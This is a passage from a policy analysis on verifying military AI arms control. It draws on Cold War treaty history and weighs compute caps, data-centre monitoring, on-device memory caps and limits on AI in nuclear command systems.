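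In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, took members of Congress, scientists and journalists to the site, where they shot more than 1,000 photographs without interference. In October, with the dispute unresolved, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to pause construction for a year, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow later offered to dismantle it if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years.

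In October 1989, foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a paper on how to bargain over the radar. The Soviet Union never finished the station or put it into operation.

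The location rule served its main purpose, which was to expose a violation without access to Soviet secrets. The United States did not have to prove that Moscow was planning a national missile defence, though it probably was not. The dispute still lasted six years, partly because the exception for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose, the kind of question the location rule was supposed to avoid. An AI agreement that capped military data centres "except for research" would have the same weakness.

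### How the dividing line aged

The line between air defence and missile defence became less useful as missiles changed. In 1972 the shortest-range missile that the two sides treated as strategic was a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both sides had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had a regional missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. The United States wanted to defend its troops and allies against such missiles, but under the old standard the treaty might have restricted that defence even if it could do little against an intercontinental missile.

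According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington and Moscow tried to redraw the line between restricted and permitted missile defences. The United States proposed to restrict only interceptors proven able to destroy targets travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia objected that a defence might work against its missiles even if it had never been tested against them, and wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor itself to 3 kilometres per second. This limit would have ruled out some designs that the US Navy was considering.

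The September 1997 compromise on the ABM Treaty set rules based on interceptor speed and on the targets used in tests. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were legal if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The same testing limits applied to faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether those interceptors complied with the treaty. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

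The American side defended the proxy as a sufficient test, while Russia worried about the capability behind it. Such a disagreement is likely whenever technology changes how the proxy relates to the capability. The original negotiators foresaw part of this problem, so they agreed to discuss limits on any future missile defence that used "other physical principles" and scheduled a review every five years. These arrangements gave the governments a forum for negotiation but could not make them want the same limits.

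### Missiles with more warheads, and ships outside the cap

On the day they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to freeze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and missile submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, and the freeze did not limit the number of warheads.

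The United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III, a missile with three separately aimed warheads, in 1970. By 1975 it had 550 of these missiles in silos, carrying 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles, including the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads. Both countries could at least triple the number of warheads on a launcher without breaking the freeze.

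In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, negotiators banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. For offensive missiles, the United States had proposed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970 that required on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union had proposed one that allowed testing to continue. Neither accepted the other's terms, so they settled for a launcher freeze, which was a less important restriction.

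A later agreement, SALT II, was meant to fix the proxy. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type would count as carrying a multiple-warhead missile. The rule again relied on tests, which outsiders could observe, but it counted some single-warhead missiles as having several. SALT II was signed in 1979 but never entered into force.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a different gap, in that it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. CNAS identifies avoiding an expensive naval arms race as a primary motive. For cruisers, a smaller type of warship, the treaty only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. The naval powers then built cruisers up to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed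 to agree on a cap for cruisers, and Britain, the United States and Japan accepted one only in 1930.

The naval treaty still stopped a battleship race that would have cost more. But a count of battleships would have overstated the restraint, because part of the competition had moved to equally visible ships that the treaty did not cap. Under the launcher freeze, by contrast, the growth took place inside the missiles that the two sides were counting.

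States can also fail to prevent a harm by banning only one way of delivering it. Before the First World War, European governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically legal because the gas came from canisters. The difference between a shell and a canister was easy to observe, but the gas harmed soldiers either way.

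### A better instrument for the original limit

Some airports have dropped the 100-millilitre limit on liquids because their new scanners can examine the liquid itself. Similarly, neutron measurements let inspectors for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Without them, the United States would have had to demand a ban on both missiles or accept that an SS-20 could be passed off as an SS-25.

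The SS-20 carried three warheads, while the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile and its container. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one, and inspectors could measure it with a detector outside the missile. Fujimoto and Benz note that the equipment was also designed to disturb military operations as little as possible. The treaty could therefore keep its narrower ban, which allowed the Soviet Union to retain its SS-25s.

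Letting inspectors bring in even a simple detector can worry a state. In July 1989, American scientists took radiation detectors aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, to see whether they could detect a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile. Hoffman writes that the Soviet hosts rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design.

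The neutron detector had an easier task than an AI inspector would have, because it only had to distinguish two known missiles by a physical difference that neither side could remove with a software update. A privacy-preserving check that reliably identified general-purpose models would let inspectors verify a narrowness limit, as the detector let them verify the missile treaty. Someone may yet build such a check, so states that adopt a proxy now should keep a way to return to the original limit.

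### Five criteria for a replacement

These cases suggest five criteria for judging any restriction that might replace a narrowness limit.

Coverage is the share of the harm that a limit would remove if everyone obeyed it. An estimate of coverage has to account for how states would adapt. A 1922 forecast that ignored cruisers or a 1972 forecast that assumed one warhead per missile would have been too optimistic.

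Observability is how likely the inspecting state is to notice a violation, and how well its evidence would convince others. The Krasnoyarsk radar was highly observable in both senses, since anyone with a map could measure its distance from the border. Observability also depends on a rule's exceptions, because an exception for a particular purpose can turn clear evidence into an argument about intentions.

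An inspection exposes secrets when the inspecting state learns more than whether the other side complied. Satellite photographs reveal little that a rival wouldn't collect anyway. A detector beside a warhead reveals more, and access to a targeting model's weights reveals even more.

Drift is how fast a proxy stops tracking the capability it stands for. The missile-range standard of 1972 was causing serious trouble about twenty years later. In AI the same process could take only a few years, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. A limit whose proxy drifts quickly must be revised often, and the parties may disagree each time.

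Breakout time is the time a state needs to reach a useful violation. For the other side, the most important part is the time left after it detects the breach. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar after roughly two years of construction and did not expect it to operate until 1987, so they had about four years to respond. A missile defence would also have needed interceptors and other radars. If a violation took only a week, the same two-year delay in detection would leave no time to respond.

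A limit that is easier to verify may track the danger less closely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds the same tradeoff in deciding when states should relax a cap on AI training. A condition that accurately reflects the danger is generally harder to verify, while a fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to safety. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards satisfying the condition, whatever its purpose. Armed forces would have a similar incentive to satisfy a proxy limit while keeping the capability it was meant to restrict.

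### Why the most verifiable limit may prevent less harm

A limit that states often break can prevent more harm than one they usually keep, if it covers more of the harm. The harm a limit prevents is roughly the harm it covers multiplied by the rate of compliance. If unrestricted military AI would cause 100 units of harm, an easily observed limit that covers 20 units and is kept 90 percent of the time would prevent about 18. A limit that is hard to observe and kept only 40 percent of the time, but covers 80 units, would prevent about 32.

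| | Harm covered | Compliance | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily observed limit | 20 units | 90% | 18 units |
| Hard-to-observe limit | 80 units | 40% | 32 units |

The harder limit prevents more harm even though states break it most of the time. If compliance with it fell to 22.5 percent, the two limits would prevent the same amount, 18 units. If states responded to the easier limit as navies did after 1922, and half of the prevented harm returned through systems outside the limit, the easier limit would prevent only 9 units.

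These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes equal compliance for harmless and harmful uses. In practice, states have the strongest reason to cheat where the gain is largest, as the deterrence condition implies. Suppose that half of the uses under the harder limit are valuable to armies and cause 70 of its 80 units of harm, and that states comply 10 percent of the time for those uses and 70 percent of the time for the others. Average compliance is still 40 percent, but the limit now prevents only 14 units of harm, 7 from each half, so the easily observed limit is now better.

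The calculation also ignores how cheating affects the state that complies. If one army keeps a limit and its rival secretly does not, the complying side may be worse off than with no agreement, even though total use of the restricted systems has fallen. Defenders of a broad but weakly verified limit therefore have to show that states would give up some of the uses that matter most, and that the reductions would not come mostly from one side.

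## Limits on computing power

Computing power is an obvious candidate for a proxy limit on military AI, because inspectors can count chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. There are three ways to limit it. A training cap restricts how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Data-centre monitoring checks what a facility's chips are running, whether a new training run or an existing model. An on-device cap restricts the processor and memory inside a weapon.

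A training cap would stop an army from building a new frontier model but not from using the models it already has. Data-centre monitoring could cover the language models in Maven. An on-device cap would affect only software that has to run on the weapon itself, for instance because the enemy is jamming its radio link.

### How much computing a model needs

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct the model.

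A model with 7 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

Training a model with 100 million parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, 1,400 times fewer than training a small chatbot. A model like this is closer in size to a system built for a single task.

To save space, engineers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. The 7-billion-parameter model then takes up about 3.5 gigabytes (GB), plus some working memory. A good phone can hold that, but the computer on a cheap drone may not be able to.

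### Thresholds in a draft agreement

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, sets a numerical cap on the computing power used to train AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Negotiators on military AI could borrow the method, although military AI is not the paper's main subject.

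The draft bans any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans further training above 10<sup>23</sup>. Any permitted run above 10<sup>22</sup> needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first check the training code. Smaller runs need no approval.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than a verbal one. One precedent they cite is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They present their own thresholds as best guesses.

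States would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The table applies the same assumptions to the two models above and to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

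| Model | Training operations | Time on 16 H100s | Memory at 4 bits | A new run under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | About an hour | 0.05 GB | Needs no approval |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About two months | 3.5 GB | Needs approval |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About ten years | About 60 GB | Banned |

The middle row matters most for weapons. A 7-billion-parameter model could interpret spoken orders aboard a drone or summarise reports at a field headquarters, but training it takes less than a tenth of the compute that the draft bans. To avoid asking for approval, a state could train one in two months on a cluster too small to declare.

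A cap on training also does not reliably separate narrow systems from general-purpose models. The draft counts self-play as training, so a swarm controller that learned from an enormous number of simulated battles could exceed the cap while a small chatbot stayed under it. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for applications it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles. If an army asked for one, the body would have to decide whether a combat system was specialised enough, a judgment the training cap was supposed to avoid.

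### Checking a training cap

Inspectors would have to both confirm that declared chips did the work their owners report and search for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worse, so excellent monitoring of declared chips can't make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

The draft first requires each state to hand over, within 120 days, a register of its clusters that lists the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number of the chips. The state must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.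 The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

Satellites and electricity records help to find undeclared sites, but only large ones. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for undeclared sites.

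Inspectors then need a record of what the declared chips did. During a training run, the operator's computers would regularly save a copy of the model and give the inspectors a fingerprint of it, called a cryptographic commitment. Baker and colleagues would add devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. An operator who faked a record would have to make it match the data from both the devices and the sensors.

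Next, the inspectors choose random stretches of the run. In a data centre that both states trust, they start from one saved copy, repeat the declared training steps and check whether they arrive at the next copy, allowing for small differences between machines. Because the inspectors choose after receiving the fingerprints, the operator cannot fake only the parts that nobody will check.

Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours. If too few remain unexplained for a banned run, the state has shown that it complied. This works much better for a high cap than for a low one, so the low cap that the drafters chose for safety makes their agreement harder to verify. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 28 hours, which is 1.3 percent of its capacity over 90 days. Inspectors who accounted for 98 percent of its work could still miss that run,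 whereas a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy the data centre for almost four months. If the operator disguised the smaller run as permitted work, re-running 100 random slices of the quarter's work would give inspectors a 73 percent chance of picking at least one that was falsely reported, and 300 slices would give them a 98 percent chance.

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower protections, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start much sooner. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the AI chip, such as monitors on network cables, which might take as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years to reach enough data centres.

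Restricting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, whereas chips running a chatbot only have to send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But one group of 128 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations on its own in about three months, so the draft's cap would require smaller groups or extra checks. The groups could still run existing models efficiently, including those an army uses to choose targets.

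### Monitoring what data centres run

To restrict the use of existing models, inspectors have to know which model a data centre is running and perhaps what people ask it. Harack and colleagues outline a procedure in which the operator, before using a model, submits a plan that identifies the model, the machines and the permitted kinds of use. While the model runs, the hardware produces commitments to the inputs and outputs. Afterwards, inspectors repeat a random sample of the computations in a neutral data centre and check them against the plan.

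In a military data centre, that sample could include target lists and war plans. A privacy-preserving check could keep these from the inspectors, if both sides trusted the neutral facility. The states could also agree to wait several months before each check, so that any leaked information would be old, but inspectors would then discover violations months late. For armed forces that don't want to reveal where their computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to a secret location.

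Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring. Their draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but they recognise that other parties may find this unfair. In an agreement about military AI, lighter checks at military sites would weaken verification where it is most needed.

Monitoring also does not limit anything until the parties agree on what the data centres may run. If they allow only narrow systems, they have adopted a narrowness limit and still have to define "narrow". They could avoid defining it by capping the number of AI chips in military data centres and letting each army decide how to use them. Inspectors could count the chips, as they once counted missile launchers. An army with few chips would have to choose between planning, targeting and office work, but it would probably give up the office work first.

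### Limits on the hardware inside a weapon

A cap on a weapon's onboard computing power eases the software update problem, because any model that operators load after an inspection must still be small enough to run on the hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could prove a weapon incapable of full autonomy by showing that its processor, memory, internal data links or power supply is inadequate for it. The same approach could keep general-purpose models off weapons.

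Capping memory is better than capping processing speed. A 7-billion-parameter language model producing ten tokens a second performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. A target recogniser that spends 20 billion operations on each video frame, at 30 frames a second, performs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so a speed limit low enough to stop the language model would also stop the recogniser. A memory cap could stop only the language model, which needs 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, because the recogniser might have only 20 million parameters, which fit in 20 MB at 8 bits each.

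A 1 GB memory cap would exclude the 7-billion-parameter model even if engineers compressed each parameter to 2 bits. It would still allow a 1-billion-parameter language model, which takes up half a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. A lower cap would exclude that model as well, but it could also leave too little room for maps and video. The rule would have to cover storage too, because a drone could keep the larger model on a memory card and read it piece by piece. This would be slow, since a conventional model uses nearly all its parameters to produce each token, or word fragment. At 4 bits per parameter and a read speed of 1 GB a second, each token would take three and a half seconds.

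The inspected state would declare the chips in each type of weapon, and inspectors would check the cap by selecting individual weapons at random. At a neutral site, technicians would identify the processor and memory, compare them with the declared design and look for connectors for adding more of either. If 5 percent of a fleet of 10,000 drones had extra memory, opening 50 drones would give inspectors a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent had it, the chance would be about 40 percent. In wartime, captured drones and wreckage would provide further evidence.

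States would resist opening their weapons for inspection, because this can expose the sensors, radio and armour as well as the memory. Designers could reduce this exposure by putting the computer in a separate module that technicians could remove and hand over, but existing weapons would need expensive changes.

A weapon with little memory can also use a bigger computer elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that relying on a remote computer still restricts the weapon, because it has to stay in contact and an enemy can jam its radio. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits their range. The cap would not stop a swarm controller or face-recognition system small enough to fit within it.

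### How a training cap loses its force

A fixed cap on training compute would allow increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. At a tenfold annual rate, the same decline would take just under two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, according to the same research.

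Lowering the cap every year would compensate for this, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research on more efficient training and better AI chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. A treaty on military AI would be much harder to negotiate if it also restricted what civilian scientists could study.

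Models can also improve after training by reasoning longer before they answer, which Daley considers a reason why training compute cannot be a permanent proxy. This reasoning takes so little compute compared with training that inspectors looking for large training runs would have no reason to notice it. If the 7-billion-parameter model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so it could do this 600 million times before it had used as much compute as its own training.

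Distillation is another way around the cap, because only the small model's own training run counts towards it, however much compute went into its teacher. The draft lets inspectors approve the methods used in runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but a recogniser or small language model can be trained with fewer.

Distributed training makes it harder to decide which sites to inspect. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency. Neither team shows that a state could already do so in secret at the largest scale, but a treaty meant to last for decades should not depend on data centres being hard to connect.

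For military purposes, the most serious weakness of a training cap is that the models already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations in mid-2025, and developers have released more since. A new cap would not remove any of the language models already in Maven. It would also give little protection against small systems, which Baker and colleagues noted may often be enough for narrow military work.

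### Advance warning without a cap

Daley proposes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China could train models as large as they liked. Before starting any run above an agreed size, they would have to declare it and open it to monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when the two did not match.

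A government that knows what its rival is training is less likely to be surprised, so it has less reason to launch an expensive emergency programme because of a rumour. But exchanging this information appeals only to states that expect any lead to be temporary. If the leading state thinks a few months' advantage could become permanent, advance warning mostly helps its rival.

The warning also has to arrive in time. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the information they provide comes too late to be a warning. A 10,000-chip data centre would finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in little more than a day, so only continuous monitoring would help. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, inspectors would have almost four months if the developer used 10,000 chips, but less than two weeks with 100,000.

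Even the limited records in this scheme could help an intelligence service. Patterns in chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and the service could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. It could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. Daley expects this to create a vicious circle in which each state withholds data to protect itself, the missing data make its rival more suspicious, and the rival demands more access. A good scheme would let the inspected state check what the inspectors had collected and kept. That would reduce leaks, but it could not control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

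The warning scheme would restrict almost nothing that a narrowness limit restricts, because it forbids only secrecy about large training runs and leaves armies free to use the resulting models. It might still be a sensible first agreement, since the two sides would have to build chip registers and record-keeping systems that a stricter treaty would also need.

### Monitoring only military computing

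Fujimoto and Benz would limit compute only for military AI. They think this would avoid many objections to monitoring general-purpose models in civilian use, including harm to innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. Their proposal rests on the hypothesis that greater compute correlates more closely with particular dangers in military systems than in AI generally. They call for experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, and want states to build monitoring infrastructure in case the relationship proves strong.

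The hypothesis is more plausible for planning than for weapons. Larger general-purpose models have usually been better at work that draws on many subjects, as strategy does. A target recogniser may gain little from extra compute once it identifies vehicles reliably, and a small swarm controller could be extremely dangerous. The experiments might therefore support a compute limit for planning systems at headquarters but not for drones.

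A limit confined to military computing would also be easy to avoid if the armed forces could use civilian data centres. The agreement would have to cover computing done for the armed forces anywhere, which again raises the problem of identifying a civilian data centre's users. Requiring the armed forces to use only dedicated data centres would make the boundary clearer, but it would also show an enemy which sites to target.

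### The objection to any arms control for AI

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, reject all these proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American and Chinese aims are fundamentally opposed and that an agreement cannot change this. They expect China to cheat while American courts and agencies make American companies comply. They add that because China is behind in frontier models and chips, slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

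Dodge and Hochberg's technical argument is that inspectors can't count AI the way they count weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change to the inventory. They say that chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.

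They propose that the United States use export controls to deny its adversaries chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing. Yet they report that buyers already get around such controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven entities seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services.

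This evidence is a real problem for a training cap. If governments don't know where past shipments of chips went, the first inventory will be incomplete, and the errors will carry over into every later calculation. It is also a problem for export controls, which depend on tracking the same chips, though they have the advantage of not needing China's cooperation. If China agreed, a treaty could put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which export controls cannot do.

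The claim that computing power is unsuited to caps is too strong. Chips and power supplies are physical, and re-running samples of the work is at least a plausible way to check large training runs. A much better objection is that one model can have many uses, so an army's compliance with a cap on training reveals little about what it does with the model. This objection applies to any agreement that lets militaries keep general-purpose models.

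Opposed political aims do not rule out agreement either. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims around the world, but they signed the ABM Treaty because each saw a benefit in limiting missile defences. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about incentives is stronger, since a state that is ahead gives up more by stopping. They also cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and tools has a half-life of five to ten years. A government that accepted those estimates might bargain before the advantage shrank, even if it shared their low opinion of China's intentions.

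### Weighing the three limits

| | Training cap | Data-centre monitoring | On-device memory cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Low, because existing and small models remain | High for planning and targeting, if the parties agree on what may run | Low to moderate, because it affects only what runs on the weapon |
| **Observability** | Good for the largest runs, poor near 10<sup>24</sup> | Poor until new equipment exists | Fairly good, through random inspection and wreckage |
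| **Secrets exposed** | Training methods and the size of chip stocks | Possibly targets and plans | Details of the weapon's hardware |
| **Drift** | Fast | Slow for a list of approved models, faster for a chip count | Moderate, as small models improve |
| **Breakout time** | Days to months for a new model, none for an existing one | Seconds or minutes to load a model | Probably weeks or months to refit a fleet |

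A training cap is the weakest of the three replacements for a narrowness limit. It is considered verifiable when applied to very large training runs, but most military uses do not require the army to conduct one. Lowering the threshold enough to affect smaller military models would make the cap much harder to verify. A cap may be worth having for other reasons, such as slowing the development of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues mainly argue for it on those grounds.

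Data-centre monitoring could cover the uses that a narrowness limit is meant to stop, but inspectors would need extensive access to military work, and the parties would still have to decide which models to allow. It is better understood as a possible way to enforce a narrowness limit than as an alternative to one.

The memory cap is the most promising limit for weapons that must work without a connection. A state could not break it with a software update, and refitting thousands of drones would give its rival some time to respond. At 200 drones a day, replacing the computers in a fleet of 10,000 would take 50 days. The inspections would be unwelcome but would reveal less than access to the model itself.

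Even a good memory cap would need regular revision. As developers make small models more capable, the cap would have to come down to keep the same general-purpose abilities off weapons. But armies would probably want to raise it, because better cameras and larger maps also need memory.

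## Limits on where military AI may be used

States could also restrict the functions or places in which armed forces use AI, instead of restricting chips or models. These deployment-context limits apply regardless of which model is used or who gives the order. The main proposals would bar AI from nuclear launch decisions, early-warning systems that detect a nuclear attack, the command of human soldiers, named regions, and attacks on named targets.

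A rule that bans AI from a list of military uses needs no definition of "narrow". A ban on AI in early warning, for example, would forbid even a small classifier that sorts radar tracks, which a narrowness limit would allow. But an army could still use the largest frontier model for anything not on the list.

### What nuclear states have promised

At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement is not a treaty and has no provision for checking compliance. It covers only the decision itself. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes that decision from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications,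 the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces.

Strictly speaking, the Lima statement limits AI's autonomy in a single function, because it allows AI anywhere in the launch process as long as a person makes the decision. A deployment-context limit would bar AI from that process even if a person made the decision.

In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This wording is broader than the Lima statement because it covers warning systems, which inform such decisions. But Shanahan, a lieutenant general who headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center in 2019, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the working paper does not mention AI. Shanahan adds that the State Department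 put nearly the same words into a draft declaration on military AI, but that the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

American officials had invited China and Russia to match the promise, GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that Beijing hesitated because Washington had already bound itself, and so would have been asking China for a concession while offering nothing new in return.

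### From a promise to a ban

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a binding ban on AI systems making nuclear launch decisions, "regardless of human oversight". They would also ban AI advice on nuclear strategy, or allow it only within tight technical limits. They argue that models can misread unfamiliar situations and that people under time pressure often defer to flawed recommendations. Human oversight makes little difference if an officer approves whatever the system recommends.

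Governments have not gone that far. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

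According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Russia objected to the resolution because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China, which abstained, gave a similar reason. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime". Four of these governments had already endorsed human control over nuclear use, so they seem to object to rules about the rest of the command system, and perhaps to other countries writing those rules.

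Talks continued in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington. In their accounts of the meeting, China affirmed that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary described a wider understanding about humans in military decisions in November. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments have readily disavowed launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

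Nuclear forces are using more AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. Six months earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. These statements could both be true, since the command analyses a lot of data outside those systems. A foreign government would find it very hard to tell whether a particular tool was inside or outside them.

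### What an outsider could see

Nuclear launch systems are among the most secret things a state has. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. An inspector who learned how they connect would also learn where to jam, deceive or attack them. The transparency-security trade-off is therefore most severe for launch systems, and states are least likely to allow inspection of them even though a violation there would matter most.

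Even a well-informed inspector might not know what counts as a violation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes, for example, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

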